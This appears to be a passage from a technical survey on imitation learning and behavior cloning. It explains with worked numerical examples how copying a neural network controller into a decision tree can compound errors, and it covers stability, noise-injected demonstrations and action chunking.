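The table gives the order of the extra cost that Foster and colleagues derive for log-loss behavior cloning of a deterministic original. M is the number of candidate policies, and m is the number of candidates per step when each step has its own policy.

| Model class | Whole run costs at most 1 | Each step costs at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | ln(M)/N | T ln(M)/N |
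| Separate policy for each step | T ln(m)/N | T² ln(m)/N |

Rajaraman and colleagues' result belongs in the bottom right cell. Their learner also faces an unknown plant and permanent mistakes. When the learner knows how the plant responds to every action, they give a method whose extra cost is at most of order |S|T^1.5/N and prove that no method can do better than |S|T/N. This case matters to engineers who copy a network, because they often have a simulator, but the method requires solving an optimization problem that is intractable in general.

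Foster and colleagues show that the linear rate in the top right cell is also a lower bound. They construct a plant with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any mistake adds at most 1 to the loss, yet no method gets its error below the order of T/N, with or without queries. Queries can still help in ways unrelated to the horizon. In one of their two-step examples, the original chooses its first action by a very complicated rule and its second by a simple one. A learner with only recordings has to copy the complicated rule. DAgger can ignore that rule and learn from a few queries how to correct the first action at the second step.

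### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the surrogate's model class contains the original controller and whether the original visits the states that the surrogate will reach. They assume unlimited data, so only the structure of the problem matters.

In the *easy* regime the class contains the original, and enough data drives ε to zero. In the *hard* regime it doesn't, and the surrogate reaches states that the original never visits. They consider T²ε unavoidable there unless the learner can query the original. In the *Goldilocks* regime the class is again too small, but the original visits every state at least occasionally, so that no state is more than C times as frequent under the surrogate as under the original. Behavior cloning then satisfies

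J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

where u is the recoverability and ε is the error on the original's states. The factor C converts that error into a limit for the surrogate's own states. On the circular track, the surrogate spends 95 percent of a 10,000-step run at position 500 and the original spends 0.1 percent there, so C is 950. If the cost is the number of disagreements, u is 1 and the bound gives 10,000 × 950 × 0.001 = 9,500, exactly the number of wrong actions. C can therefore be so large that the bound is no help, and the engineer can't compute it without running the surrogate.

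With a simulator, the engineer can estimate how often the surrogate visits each state and give recordings from frequently visited states more weight in training. Spencer and colleagues prove that this removes C from the bound, up to the error in the estimated weights. Reweighting doesn't work in the hard regime, because some states the surrogate visits have no recordings to reweight.

They speculate that many real problems are Goldilocks problems, but found that the usual benchmarks are easy. With 25 recorded runs, behavior cloning scored 500 out of 500 on balancing a pole, the same as the original controller. It did slightly better than the original on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186. On Walker2d it averaged 5,349 against 5,496, but the copies' scores had a spread of 634, compared with 89 for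 the original. An average close to the original's can therefore include some much worse results, which matters more for safety than for a benchmark ranking.

Foster and colleagues also designed their Walker2d experiment to be in the easy regime. Neither set of results is evidence that a small tree would do as well. Spencer and colleagues ask for benchmarks in which the learner's class differs from the original's.

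### Copying the wrong cue

A surrogate can also fail because it has learned a rule that fits the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on the full image learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. The same network drives well with the dashboard masked.

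De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the input of five simulated tasks. In Pong, they drew it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The surrogate given this number had a lower error on held-out recordings than one without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them. In closed loop, the network with past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

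A surrogate that relies on a misleading cue looks like a case of ordinary covariate shift, with low held-out error and poor driving. The engineer can tell the two apart by removing the cue, which raises the held-out error but improves the driving. If the surrogate failed only because it reached unfamiliar states, there would be no general reason for less information to help.

The dispute with Spencer and colleagues over whether to call this a causal problem remains open, and the experiments partly support each side. In some tasks the surrogate with the extra input caught up after many more recordings, as one would expect if the problem were a shortage of data, but in others it never did. Spencer and colleagues report reasonable results from repeating such experiments with stronger optimization and other model classes.

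To find the real causes of the original controller's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of the inputs, ran it in the plant with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. This took tens of runs on two simple control tasks. They also tried querying the original controller in states where the network's action depended on which subset it used. Querying needed far fewer queries than DAgger on those two tasks, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

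An engineer copying a network can test whether it responds to the brake light by feeding it the same state with the light on and then off, and comparing its actions. An engineer copying a human driver can't easily run this test on thousands of states. The test is especially useful when the copy is a small tree, which has room for only a few splits and may use the first on whichever input best predicts the recorded actions.

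### When the tree cannot contain the network

The horizon-free results above all depend on realizability, which a small tree seldom satisfies. Suppose a network chooses between two actions according to whether x + y exceeds 1, with x and y each between 0 and 1. A tree that splits on one input at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. With 25 columns and one threshold in each, the tree has 50 leaves and disagrees with the network on 1 percent of the square. Doubling the leaves only halves the error.

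The run-level error is much harder to reduce. If the states at successive steps were independent draws from the square, the 50-leaf tree would disagree at least once in 63 percent of 100-step runs. Keeping q at 1 percent over 1,000 steps would take about 50,000 leaves, but a tree is useful only if it is small enough to verify.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how well a learner can do in such cases. They compare the learned policy with the best one in the class by measuring each policy's squared Hellinger distance from the original over whole runs. With unlimited data, a method with an *approximation factor* of 3 returns a policy whose squared distance is at most three times that of the best one.

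For log loss they prove a factor of order T ln(W)/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and W is the largest ratio of the original's probability for an action to a candidate's. A deterministic tree gives probability 0 to every action except the one it chooses, so W is infinite if the tree ever disagrees with the original, and the result doesn't apply. Foster and colleagues have a horizon-free guarantee for classes that don't contain the original, but it uses a stricter distance that is also infinite for such a tree.

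Rohatgi and colleagues offer a remedy for distillation, where the engineer can look up the probability that the original policy gave to each recorded action. They mix a small share of that probability into the surrogate's probability before taking the logarithm. This removes W from the factor, which is then of order T ln(TN)/δ. When both policies are deterministic, the modified loss is 0 for agreement and the same positive number for every disagreement, so minimizing it means choosing the tree with the fewest wrong actions, which engineers would do anyway.

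The factor T arises because the tree with the fewest wrong actions may not have the fewest runs containing one. Suppose one tree disagrees with the network at every step in 1 percent of 100-step runs, and another disagrees at a single random step in half of the runs. Their per-step errors are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, so the program picks the second tree, even though its q is fifty times as large. If the first wrong action in a run causes a permanent failure that costs 1 per step, the first tree adds an expected cost of 1 per run and the second about 25.

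No choice of per-step loss removes this factor in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits the policy step by step can be off by a factor of order T, even with exact knowledge of the original at every step it has reached. Their proof uses a separate policy for each step and a class whose best member is extremely close to the original, so it doesn't show how large the loss is for a shared tree with a sizeable error. Another method they analyze compares candidates over whole runs and achieves a constant factor, but it is impractical for large classes. It takes little compute for a short list of candidates, so an engineer who has trained twenty trees could use it to choose among them and avoid picking the second tree in the example.

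The inequality J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + Rq does not assume realizability, so the engineer can estimate q directly on fresh runs of the network. If the tree agrees with the network at every step of 300 independent runs, q is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever the horizon. A small tree will rarely pass this test. Farooq and Iqbal's tree disagreed with the network on 2.1 percent of held-out pairs, and if those disagreements were spread independently over time, 88 percent of 100-step runs would contain at least one. Most of the disagreements may be harmless, but to rely on that, the engineer has to show that the network can recover from them and that the tree's error stays low on the states the tree itself visits.

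## Continuous actions: when small errors grow exponentially

Many controllers output a real number, such as a force or a steering angle, rather than choosing from a short list of actions. A surrogate fitted to such a controller by regression gives a slightly different output in almost every state. The bounds T²ε and Rq count disagreements, so for this surrogate they are at least as high as the highest possible cost of a run. A useful bound has to account for the size of each difference and how it affects the plant afterward.

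### Why counting disagreements fails

Suppose a learner must learn a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, and it sees n noise-free samples at random points. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, so a thousand samples give an error of about 0.001. But its worst-case expected 0-1 error is 1 for every n, because the function can take infinitely many values between two samples and the learner has no chance of guessing the right one exactly.

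The log loss has the same problem. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that a surrogate that spreads its probability over a continuous range gives probability 0 to any single action. Every run therefore contains a disagreement, so q is 1 and the horizon-free bound rises to the maximum loss.

The proofs of T²ε and Rq don't carry over if an engineer counts only action differences above a tolerance, such as 0.01. The proofs need the two runs to be identical until the first disagreement. With a tolerance, the runs drift apart before the first counted disagreement, so the two controllers are then acting in different states. Rounding all actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

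### How far two runs drift apart

Start both controllers in the same state and expose them to the same disturbances. Let d_t be the distance between the two states after t steps, and make two assumptions:

- In one step, the surrogate's error moves the plant by at most δ from where the original's action would have taken it.
- The loop stretches distances by a factor of at most L. Two runs that are a distance d apart are at most Ld apart one step later.

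The distance after the next step is then at most L times the old distance plus δ. Since d_0 = 0, we get d_1 ≤ δ, d_2 ≤ δ(1 + L), d_3 ≤ δ(1 + L + L²), and so on. The geometric series adds up to

d_t ≤ δ(L^t - 1)/(L - 1)

If L = 1, the bound is tδ, the sum of the single-step errors. If L is below 1, the bound is δ(1 - L^t)/(1 - L), which is at most δ/(1 - L) however long the run is. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.001.

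| Stretch factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.026 | 45 | 414,000 |

More accurate training helps little when L is above 1. At L = 1.2, cutting the error to a tenth delays the failure by only about 13 steps, and an error of 0.000001 becomes a deviation of 1 by step 67. With discrete actions, if the controller chose the wrong action in a 0.000001 share of states, the extra cost over those 67 steps would be at most T²ε, or 0.0045.

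It matters whose loop L describes and on whose states we measure δ. Write S(x) for the state that follows x under the surrogate and O(x) for the state that follows it under the original. If the surrogate's run is at x while the original's run is at x*, their next states differ by S(x) - O(x*). We can split this difference in two ways:

- S(x) - O(x*) = [S(x) - S(x*)] + [S(x*) - O(x*)]
- S(x) - O(x*) = [S(x) - O(x)] + [O(x) - O(x*)]

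In the first line, L belongs to the surrogate's loop and δ is the error on the original's states. In the second, L belongs to the original's loop and δ is the error on the surrogate's own states. Surrogate B from the temperature example always outputs 0.001. Its error on the original's states is 0.001 and its own loop has L = 1.2, so the first line gives 0.005(1.2^t - 1), which is exactly B's deviation. In the second line, L = 0.5 shrinks deviations, but B's error on its own states reaches 0.69 by step 29. The bound at step 30 is therefore 1.38, and B's actual deviation is 1.18.

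In the first split, recordings of the original give a small δ but no information about the surrogate's L. In the second, the engineer can often expect a good L because the original works, but the recordings don't measure δ.

Some analyses avoid this difficulty by assumption. *SegDiff* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, assumes that the learned policy stays within a fixed error of the original over the whole state space. B violates this assumption because its error grows with the deviation. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) instead uses the error on the original's run and derives a continuous-time version of the bound. This bound multiplies that error by (L_a/β)(e^(βt) - 1), where L_a reflects how strongly actions affect the plant and β is the growth rate.

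### Stability of the plant and stability of the loop

Whether L is below 1 is a question of stability, and control theorists distinguish two kinds. A plant is *open-loop stable* if two runs from different starting states converge when both receive the same fixed sequence of actions. A plant and a policy together are *closed-loop stable* if the runs converge when the policy chooses the actions. For the plant y' = ay + v with the policy v = ky, the plant is open-loop stable if a lies between -1 and 1, and the loop is stable if a + k does. The temperature plant has a = 1.2 and the original policy has k = -0.7, so the plant is unstable without control, but the loop is stable because a + k = 0.5.

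Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability called *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x' and actions u and u', satisfy

|x_(t+1) - x'_(t+1)| ≤ Cρ^t |x_1 - x'_1| + C(ρ^(t-1) |u_1 - u'_1| + ... + ρ |u_(t-1) - u'_(t-1)| + |u_t - u'_t|)

"Incremental" means that the definition compares two runs instead of comparing one run with a resting point. "Input-to-state" means that it bounds differences in the states using differences in the actions. The first term is the effect of different starting states, which fades over time. In the second, the effect of an action difference is multiplied by ρ at each later step. If the two runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than e, summing the geometric series bounds the distance between them by Ce/(1 - ρ).

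The same inequality defines closed-loop stability if u is an extra push added to the policy's action. For y' = ay + v, C = 1 in both cases, and ρ is |a| for the plant alone and |a + k| for the closed loop.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe this property as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. A small wrong action has a small effect that fades once the original controller takes over. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) proves a similar link, that incremental stability is equivalent to a regularity condition on value functions when an adversary may choose the reward. A value function gives the long-run reward expected from each state.

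Zhang and colleagues say that open-loop stability is common in robotics. Many robot policies output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Together, the arm and this controller form the plant that the policy controls, and that plant is already stable.

Imitation can be unsafe even when the original loop is stable, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The surrogate's errors act as disturbances to the original loop, and a stable loop keeps the effect of small disturbances small. But if the surrogate destabilizes the plant, the disturbances themselves grow exponentially.

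### A surrogate that destabilizes a stable plant

In the plant y' = 0.9y + v, any deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step without control. With the original controller, v = -0.4y, it halves at each step, as in the temperature example. Every recording again starts at y = 0 and stays there.

The surrogate v = 0.3y + 0.001 has an error of 0.001 on these recordings. When it controls the plant, y follows y' = 1.2y + 0.001, the same rule as with surrogate B on the temperature plant, and passes the limit of 1 at step 30. The plant is stable both on its own and under the original controller, so the surrogate's actions cause all of the growth.

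The one-leaf tree v = 0.001 also has an error of 0.001. On this plant it gives y' = 0.9y + 0.001, which settles at 0.01. The surrogate only had to leave the plant alone, which an engineer might expect any sensible training program to learn. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case where the surrogate can't do this because it would contradict the recordings.

### The exponential lower bound

Their theorem concerns *simple* surrogates. A simple surrogate depends only on the current state, and its average action varies smoothly with the state, without jumps or sharp bends. Any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Smooth networks qualify whether they are deterministic or add Gaussian noise of fixed size, a popular design.

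The theorem gives a family of plants and originals in which everything looks benign. Plants and originals are smooth and deterministic, and each plant is exponentially stable both alone and under its original. A learner that receives n recorded runs can get its error on the original's states down to some ε_n, for example of the order of 1/√n. Yet for every learning method that returns a simple surrogate, the family contains a case in which the expected extra cost in closed loop is at least of the order of

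1.05^T × ε_n

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the surrogate is but not on n. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130. With an error of order 1/√n, a learner would need about 17,000 times as many recordings to cancel it.

The result covers behavior cloning, methods that infer the original's reward and even methods that know the true cost, as long as they don't interact with the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the probability of large deviations doesn't shrink as n grows, so a few rare runs don't explain the result.

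#### Two plants that look the same

The proof rests on the two plants with identical recordings mentioned earlier. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.4, the state is a pair (y, z), the action is a pair (v, w), and the plants are

- Plant 1: y' = 1.4y + 0.6z + v and z' = -0.6y + 0.2z + w
- Plant 2: y' = -0.9y + 0.6z + v and z' = 0.2z + w

Both return to rest if v and w are 0. In plant 1, y would grow by 40 percent per step on its own, but its interaction with z brings it back.

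The original for plant 1 is v = -1.4y - 0.6z, w = 0.6y. The original for plant 2 is v = 0.9y - 0.6z, w = 0. Each sets y to 0 in one step on its own plant and lets z shrink to a fifth of its value. If the recordings start at y = 0, y stays at 0 and both originals apply v = -0.6z and w = 0, so the recordings are identical.

A linear surrogate that fits them must have the form v = ay - 0.6z, w = by, with a and b unknown. The term -0.6z cancels the influence of z on y, so each step multiplies y by 1.4 + a in plant 1 and by -0.9 + a in plant 2. These factors differ by 2.3 for any a. Stability requires both to lie between -1 and 1, an interval 2 wide, so at least one plant diverges. The best compromise is a = -0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and -1.15.

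Doing nothing would be safe in both plants, but in the recordings the original applies -0.6z. The surrogate copies this, which removes the interaction that kept plant 1 stable.

The full proof needs something to push y away from 0, because a learner could copy these linear originals exactly from a few noise-free recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in a separate region, where the original follows a nonlinear function that no finite set of recordings determines. The surrogate's first action there is off by about ε_n, which moves y away from 0. The original lands exactly at rest, so the recordings never show how it would correct a deviation in y. Smoothness then forces the surrogate to behave almost like a linear rule near the resting point. A learner could keep both plants stable by deliberately departing from the recordings along z, but this incurs at least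 a fixed loss, which sets the ceiling.

#### Surrogates that escape the bound

Each condition on the surrogate is necessary for this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues explain why with the plant y' = ±ρy + v, where the learner knows ρ > 1 but not the sign. A smooth rule v = ky fails for one of the signs. A surrogate that keeps track of time can alternate between -ρy and ρy, and one of the two sends y to 0, where it stays. If the surrogate instead chooses between them by coin toss at every step, y almost surely reaches 0 eventually, but it grows by a factor of 2ρ with every wrong toss.

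A deterministic surrogate without memory can do it too if it isn't smooth. It divides the line into rings around 0 that get narrower toward the center, and alternates between -ρy and ρy from one ring to the next. Each step with the wrong sign multiplies the deviation by 2ρ. After at most two such steps the state is in the next ring out, where the sign is correct, so the deviation never grows by more than a factor of (2ρ)², about 5.8 for ρ = 1.2.

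These tricks fail if the plant is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in this case some plant in the family forces an expected extra cost of order 2^T × ε_n, up to a constant ceiling, on every method that has only recordings. This holds even if the surrogate is random, has jumps or remembers the whole run. The original controllers in the proof cancel any disturbance in one step. The proof needs a state with enough dimensions, 43 for T = 100, to prevent a surrogate from finding the right correction by trying different responses. They suspect that this requirement is not specific to their proof, since in one dimension the ring strategy works even on an unstable plant.

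#### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues used a plant of this family with four state variables in the experiment where validation loss fell while closed-loop error rose. They trained on 8,192 recorded runs and tested each method from 80 starting states, with runs of up to 32 steps. As before, they measured the largest deviation in y.

Ordinary behavior cloning with a squared-error loss drifted rapidly. A *diffusion policy*, a network that produces an action by removing noise from random numbers step by step, did better. Diffusion policies that planned 4 or 8 actions at once and executed them without observing the state during execution did better still, and their error didn't grow exponentially. Behavior cloning with noise-based data augmentation also beat ordinary behavior cloning.

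Random actions and no action at all produced larger deviations than the learned policies at first, but these deviations didn't accumulate and ended up smaller. This doesn't make them good controllers, because the plant is stable without control and the measure ignores how well a policy copies the original in the other directions. The comparison shows that the learned feedback made the deviations grow.

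The researchers weakened the instability slightly to make longer runs easier to display. In their plant, a surrogate that copies the response to z but ignores y would multiply y by 1.125 at each step, or by about 43 over 32 steps. The results come from one designed plant with small networks, so they show that the mechanism operates in practice but not how often engineers will encounter it.

### How much of this applies to a distilled tree

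The lower bounds assume that the learner doesn't know the plant, can't query the original controller after the recordings end and, for stable plants, returns a smooth surrogate. An engineer who copies a network into a decision tree for verification usually has a model of the plant, can run the network on any input and gets a surrogate that isn't smooth. So none of the lower bounds applies directly, but some of the risk they describe remains.

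#### The engineer has a plant model

A learner that knows the plant can avoid exponential error growth by considering only surrogates that keep the loop stable, although the search may be slow. On the plant y' = 0.9y + v, for instance, it would reject every rule v = ky with k above 0.1 or below -1.9.

A rough model is often enough to keep the loop stable. If the engineer knows only that the plant's factor lies between 0.8 and 1.3, any k between -1.8 and -0.3 works across that range. The two plants in the proof are much further apart and need corrections of opposite sign. Most engineers know at least the sign of a control's effect, such as which way a steering wheel turns the car.

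However, a standard tree-learning program fits only the recorded pairs, so it returns the same tree whether or not a plant model exists. The engineer benefits from the model only by testing the tree against it or by training in a way that uses it.

A model fitted to data also has errors. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) presents a controller for a plant whose equations are only partly known. Because the bound on the model error is probabilistic, the closed loop is incrementally stable and stays inside the safe set only with a stated probability.

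#### The tree isn't smooth

For stable plants, the ceiling in the lower bound drops toward 0 as the surrogate becomes steeper or more sharply bent. A tree jumps at every split, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any extra error for a tree. A tree could in principle use the ring strategy, at least down to the size of its smallest leaves, but ordinary training wouldn't lead it to build the rings because they don't improve its fit to the recordings.

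Jumps in a controller's output are a separate danger. Suppose a tree with two leaves controls the plant y' = 0.9y + v. It outputs 0.001 if y is at most 0.005 and 0.1 otherwise. The second leaf might come from a few recordings in which the output was large because of another input, which this tree ignores. On recordings at y = 0, the tree's error is 0.001. In closed loop, starting from y = 0, the state rises toward 0.01 but crosses the split at step 7. It then rises toward 1 and is above 0.9 by step 29.

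Cao and Xie prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. They study surrogates that round the original's action to one of finitely many values. A tree also has finitely many outputs, but it groups states rather than actions. In one of their cases, the plant is exponentially stable and the original is smooth enough that nearby states get similar actions. However small the average rounding error on the original's states, the rounded policy still loses a fixed amount of reward at every step, so its total loss is proportional to T. Gaussian disturbances weaken this result only slightly.

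The trouble comes from rounding schemes that are accurate on average but coarse in rare places. Evenly spaced bins change every action by at most a fixed amount, and for them Cao and Xie obtain a loss proportional to T times that amount. Their theorem requires, among other conditions, that the original controller's slope times the plant's amplification of action differences be below 1. In the example, this product is 0.4 × 1/(1 - 0.9) = 4, so the theorem doesn't apply. But if the surrogate is the rounded original, the second split of the deviation covers this case. The original's loop halves deviations at each step, so a rounding error of at most e in every state keeps the surrogate within 2e of the original.

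Only the second decomposition is useful for a tree. The first needs a finite stretch factor L for the surrogate's loop, and a tree has none, because two arbitrarily close states on either side of a threshold can receive quite different actions. The engineer therefore needs to know the tree's error on the states that the tree visits.

On a stable plant, a regression tree has one advantage over a linear surrogate in that its actions are bounded. Each leaf outputs an average of recorded actions, so the tree never acts more strongly than the original did in the recordings. If all recorded actions lie between -0.1 and 0.1, the tree's action can differ from the original's by at most 0.2 on runs where the original also stays in that range. On the plant y' = 0.9y + v, the deviation then can't exceed 0.2/(1 - 0.9) = 2, though this may still be unsafe.

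An unstable plant has no such limit. The tree's action is constant within a leaf, so the plant gets no feedback there, and on the temperature plant the gap between two runs in the same leaf grows by 20 percent per step. Even the good tree with 200 leaves never brings that plant to rest. Starting from 0, the state goes to -0.0035, -0.0007, 0.0027 and -0.0003, and keeps moving back and forth within a narrow band.

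#### The network answers questions

Being able to query the original controller makes the greatest difference. In the example with the stable plant, one query is enough, because at y = 0.1 the original outputs -0.04, which rules out a slope of +0.3. For the pair of plants from the proof, a query at y = 1 and z = 0 distinguishes the two originals, since one outputs v = -1.4 and the other v = 0.9.

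The engineer can also compute how the network's output changes with each input, without visiting other states. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* trains the surrogate to match such derivatives as well as the actions, and proves a tighter bound on its error. A tree can't use this method directly, because its slope is 0 inside every leaf.

But the engineer has to ask about states that the original doesn't visit. Simchowitz and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work by Pfrommer and colleagues that specifies where the surrogate has to be accurate. Suppose the original's loop is exponentially incrementally stable with constants C and ρ. If the surrogate's error is at most

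(1 - ρ)r/C

in every state within a distance r of the original's run, the surrogate's run stays within r of it. The proof goes step by step. As long as the surrogate has stayed within r, all its errors so far were below that limit. The stable loop turns errors of that size into a deviation of at most C/(1 - ρ) times as much, which is r, so the next state is within r as well.

We can check this against the examples, in which the original's loop has C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so the permitted error is r/2:

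- The 200-leaf tree has an error of at most 0.0035, and the condition holds for r = 0.007, the limit on its deviation found earlier.
- On the stable plant, the one-leaf tree v = 0.001 has an error of up to 0.001 + 0.4r within a distance r. This is at most r/2 once r reaches 0.01, which is where the tree settles.
- The surrogate v = 0.3y + 0.001 has an error of up to 0.001 + 0.7r, which is more than r/2 for every r. The condition never holds, and the surrogate diverges.

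The condition concerns the largest error in a tube around the run, so an average over recorded states can't establish it. Querying the original at finitely many states can't either, unless something limits how much the two policies change between those states. Recordings of a good original are also scarcest in this tube. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behavior cloning with smooth policies avoids exponential error growth if the recordings are spread out around the original's runs.

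## Fixes without further queries: perturbed demonstrations and action chunking

Recordings of a good controller usually cover only a narrow range of states, because the controller keeps the plant close to its usual path. An engineer can widen that range by adding a small random perturbation to each action while the original controller is running. The plant drifts off the path, the original brings it back, and the surrogate learns these corrections from the recordings by ordinary behavior cloning. The engineer records once, before training, and doesn't have to run the surrogate to find out which states it reaches.

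Zhang and colleagues trace reports of compounding error to Pomerleau's 1988 work on ALVINN, a neural network for steering a land vehicle. In 2017 Laskey and colleagues published DART, which injects noise into the expert's actions during recording. DART alternates between recording and training because it shapes the noise according to the imitation controller learned so far. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues showed that a single round of recording and training with unshaped noise can be enough.

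### What the pushes add to the recordings

In the temperature example, y' = 1.2y + v with the original v = -0.7y, every recording had y = 0. Suppose a program now adds a random push between -0.1 and 0.1 to each action. The plant then follows y' = 0.5y + push, so the deviation varies between -0.2 and 0.2, and the recordings pair each state it visits with the original's action, -0.7y. Surrogate B, which always outputs 0.001, now has an error of up to about 0.14 on the recordings. A line-fitting program can recover the slope of -0.7 from any two different states.

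The program has to record the action the original chose, without the push, or the surrogate trains on random errors. Zhang and colleagues tried recording actions with and without the push on HalfCheetah, using pushes of about 0.4 on action values that range from -1 to 1. Training on the pushed actions severely hurt performance, while training on the clean ones improved it.

The recordings contain corrections only for states that the pushes reached. A tree trained on them might have an outermost leaf for all y above 0.15 that outputs about -0.12, the average recorded action there. That leaf also covers states far beyond 0.2, where there are no recordings. In this leaf the plant follows y' = 1.2y - 0.12, so a deviation below 0.6 shrinks and one above 0.6 grows until it passes the safety limit of 1. The original controller would have halved the deviation at each step. Pushes twice as large would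 raise the threshold from 0.6 to about 1.2, past the safety limit, but the engineer would have to drive the real plant further from its normal state to collect the data.

### How much spread is enough

The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues on spread-out recordings requires the original's states to be *well spread*. This means that the states at a given step have a probability density, and that the density changes only gradually inside some bounded convex region. Let p be the probability that a state lies outside this region or within a fixed margin of its edge. The theorem assumes that

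- the original's states are well spread at every step after the first;
- the original's loop is exponentially incrementally stable with constants C and ρ (the plant alone may be unstable);
- the original and the surrogate are deterministic, bounded and smooth;
- the imitation error E on the original's states is already below a threshold, which is lower if the density changes more abruptly.

E is the root-mean-square action error at each step, added up over the run. The extra cost in closed loop is then at most

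c d T C²/(1 - ρ)² × (E + √p)

where d is the number of state variables and c depends on d and on how large and how curved the policies are. The horizon is now a factor instead of an exponent. The other factors are still large. With one state variable c is at least 8, so for an original that halves deviations (C = 1, ρ = 0.5) the multiplier is at least 32T. If each step costs at most 1, the theorem is informative over 100 steps only if E is below about 0.03, or 0.0003 per step, and p is below about 0.001.

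The first premise is the hardest to meet. If the temperature plant starts anywhere between -1 and 1, the original controller brings it within 0.000001 of 0 after 20 steps. The better the original corrects deviations, the less the recorded states spread out, unless something keeps pushing the plant away. Simchowitz and colleagues mention adding Gaussian noise to the actions as one way to spread the states, in plants where the actions can move every state variable.

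Zhang and colleagues drop that last requirement. They argue that a surrogate's errors reach the plant only through its actions, as does the noise. A bad steering policy may put a car on the wrong side of the road but not in the air, so the training data don't need to include a car in the air. The tube condition from the previous section requires an error of at most (1 - ρ)r/C within a distance r of the original's run. Under this argument, it has to hold only in the directions in which actions can push the plant, apart from a remainder of order r². Noise of equal strength in all action directions also puts the most data where deviations grow most.

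They measure closed-loop error by the squared gaps in state and action between the two runs, capped at 1 per step and summed. If half of the recorded runs are clean and half have noise of size σ, this error is at most a constant times

(T/σ²) × squared imitation error on the mixed recordings

The premises are that the original's closed loop is exponentially stable, that the plant and both policies are smooth, and that σ stays below a limit set by that smoothness. The plant may be unstable without control. In that case, ordinary recordings can't in general prevent the error from growing exponentially.

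The clean runs are necessary. Zhang and colleagues construct two originals that can be told apart perfectly from one clean run. With many action variables, though, any learner that has only noisy runs will very probably confuse them. Noisy runs rarely pass through the exact states of the clean path, so a difference confined to those states doesn't show up. The paper's bound for noisy runs alone also contains a term that grows with σ², which favors tiny pushes. Mixing in clean runs removes this term, so larger pushes help until they reach the smoothness limit.

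In the HalfCheetah tests, this single round of recording did about as well as DAgger and DART, which both collect data in several rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the unshaped noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. The share of clean runs hardly mattered on HalfCheetah once there were enough noisy runs. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much additional rounds would help.

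The theorem covers smooth surrogates on a deterministic plant, so it does not apply to a decision tree, although a tree still benefits from corrections in its training data. It also does not cover gusts of wind, which may push a drone in a direction, or with a force, that noise on the motor commands never produced.

### Committing to several actions at once

*Action chunking* changes the surrogate but not the recordings. A chunked policy reads the state, outputs the next several actions and executes them all before reading the state again. The technique became common in robotics in 2023. It can seem backward, because feedback normally keeps a plant under control.

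The stable plant y' = 0.9y + v from the previous section shows how less feedback can help. There the surrogate v = 0.3y + 0.001 multiplied deviations by 1.2 at each step. To plan several actions ahead, a surrogate needs some implicit model of how the plant will respond. Suppose its model is badly wrong and has the plant as y' = 0.2y + v. In the model the loop is stable, because 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so from a deviation y the surrogate plans the actions 0.3y, 0.15y, 0.075y and so on, apart from the small offset. On the real plant, a chunk of n steps multiplies the deviation by

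1.75 × 0.9^n - 0.75 × 0.5^n

| Steps per chunk | Deviation multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.61 |

With chunks of six or more steps, each chunk ends with a smaller deviation than it began with. With the 0.001 offset included, the deviation never exceeds 0.034 for ten-step chunks, but passes 1 at step 30 for one-step chunks. Within a long chunk, the planned actions shrink because the loop is stable in the surrogate's model, and the deviation shrinks because the real plant is stable on its own. A surrogate that reads the state at every step restarts the plan each time, so it always applies the plan's first action, which is the largest and pushes the plant in the wrong direction.

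Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for plants that are exponentially incrementally stable without control. If the surrogate's rule is stable on its own implicit model, and the chunks are long enough, the real loop is stable too, however wrong the model is. The closed-loop error is then at most the imitation error times a constant that doesn't depend on T. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants. The surrogate must execute the chunk, since predicting ten actions and using only the first brings back the one-step loop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the rule is stable on the model, and that ordinary training doesn't enforce this.

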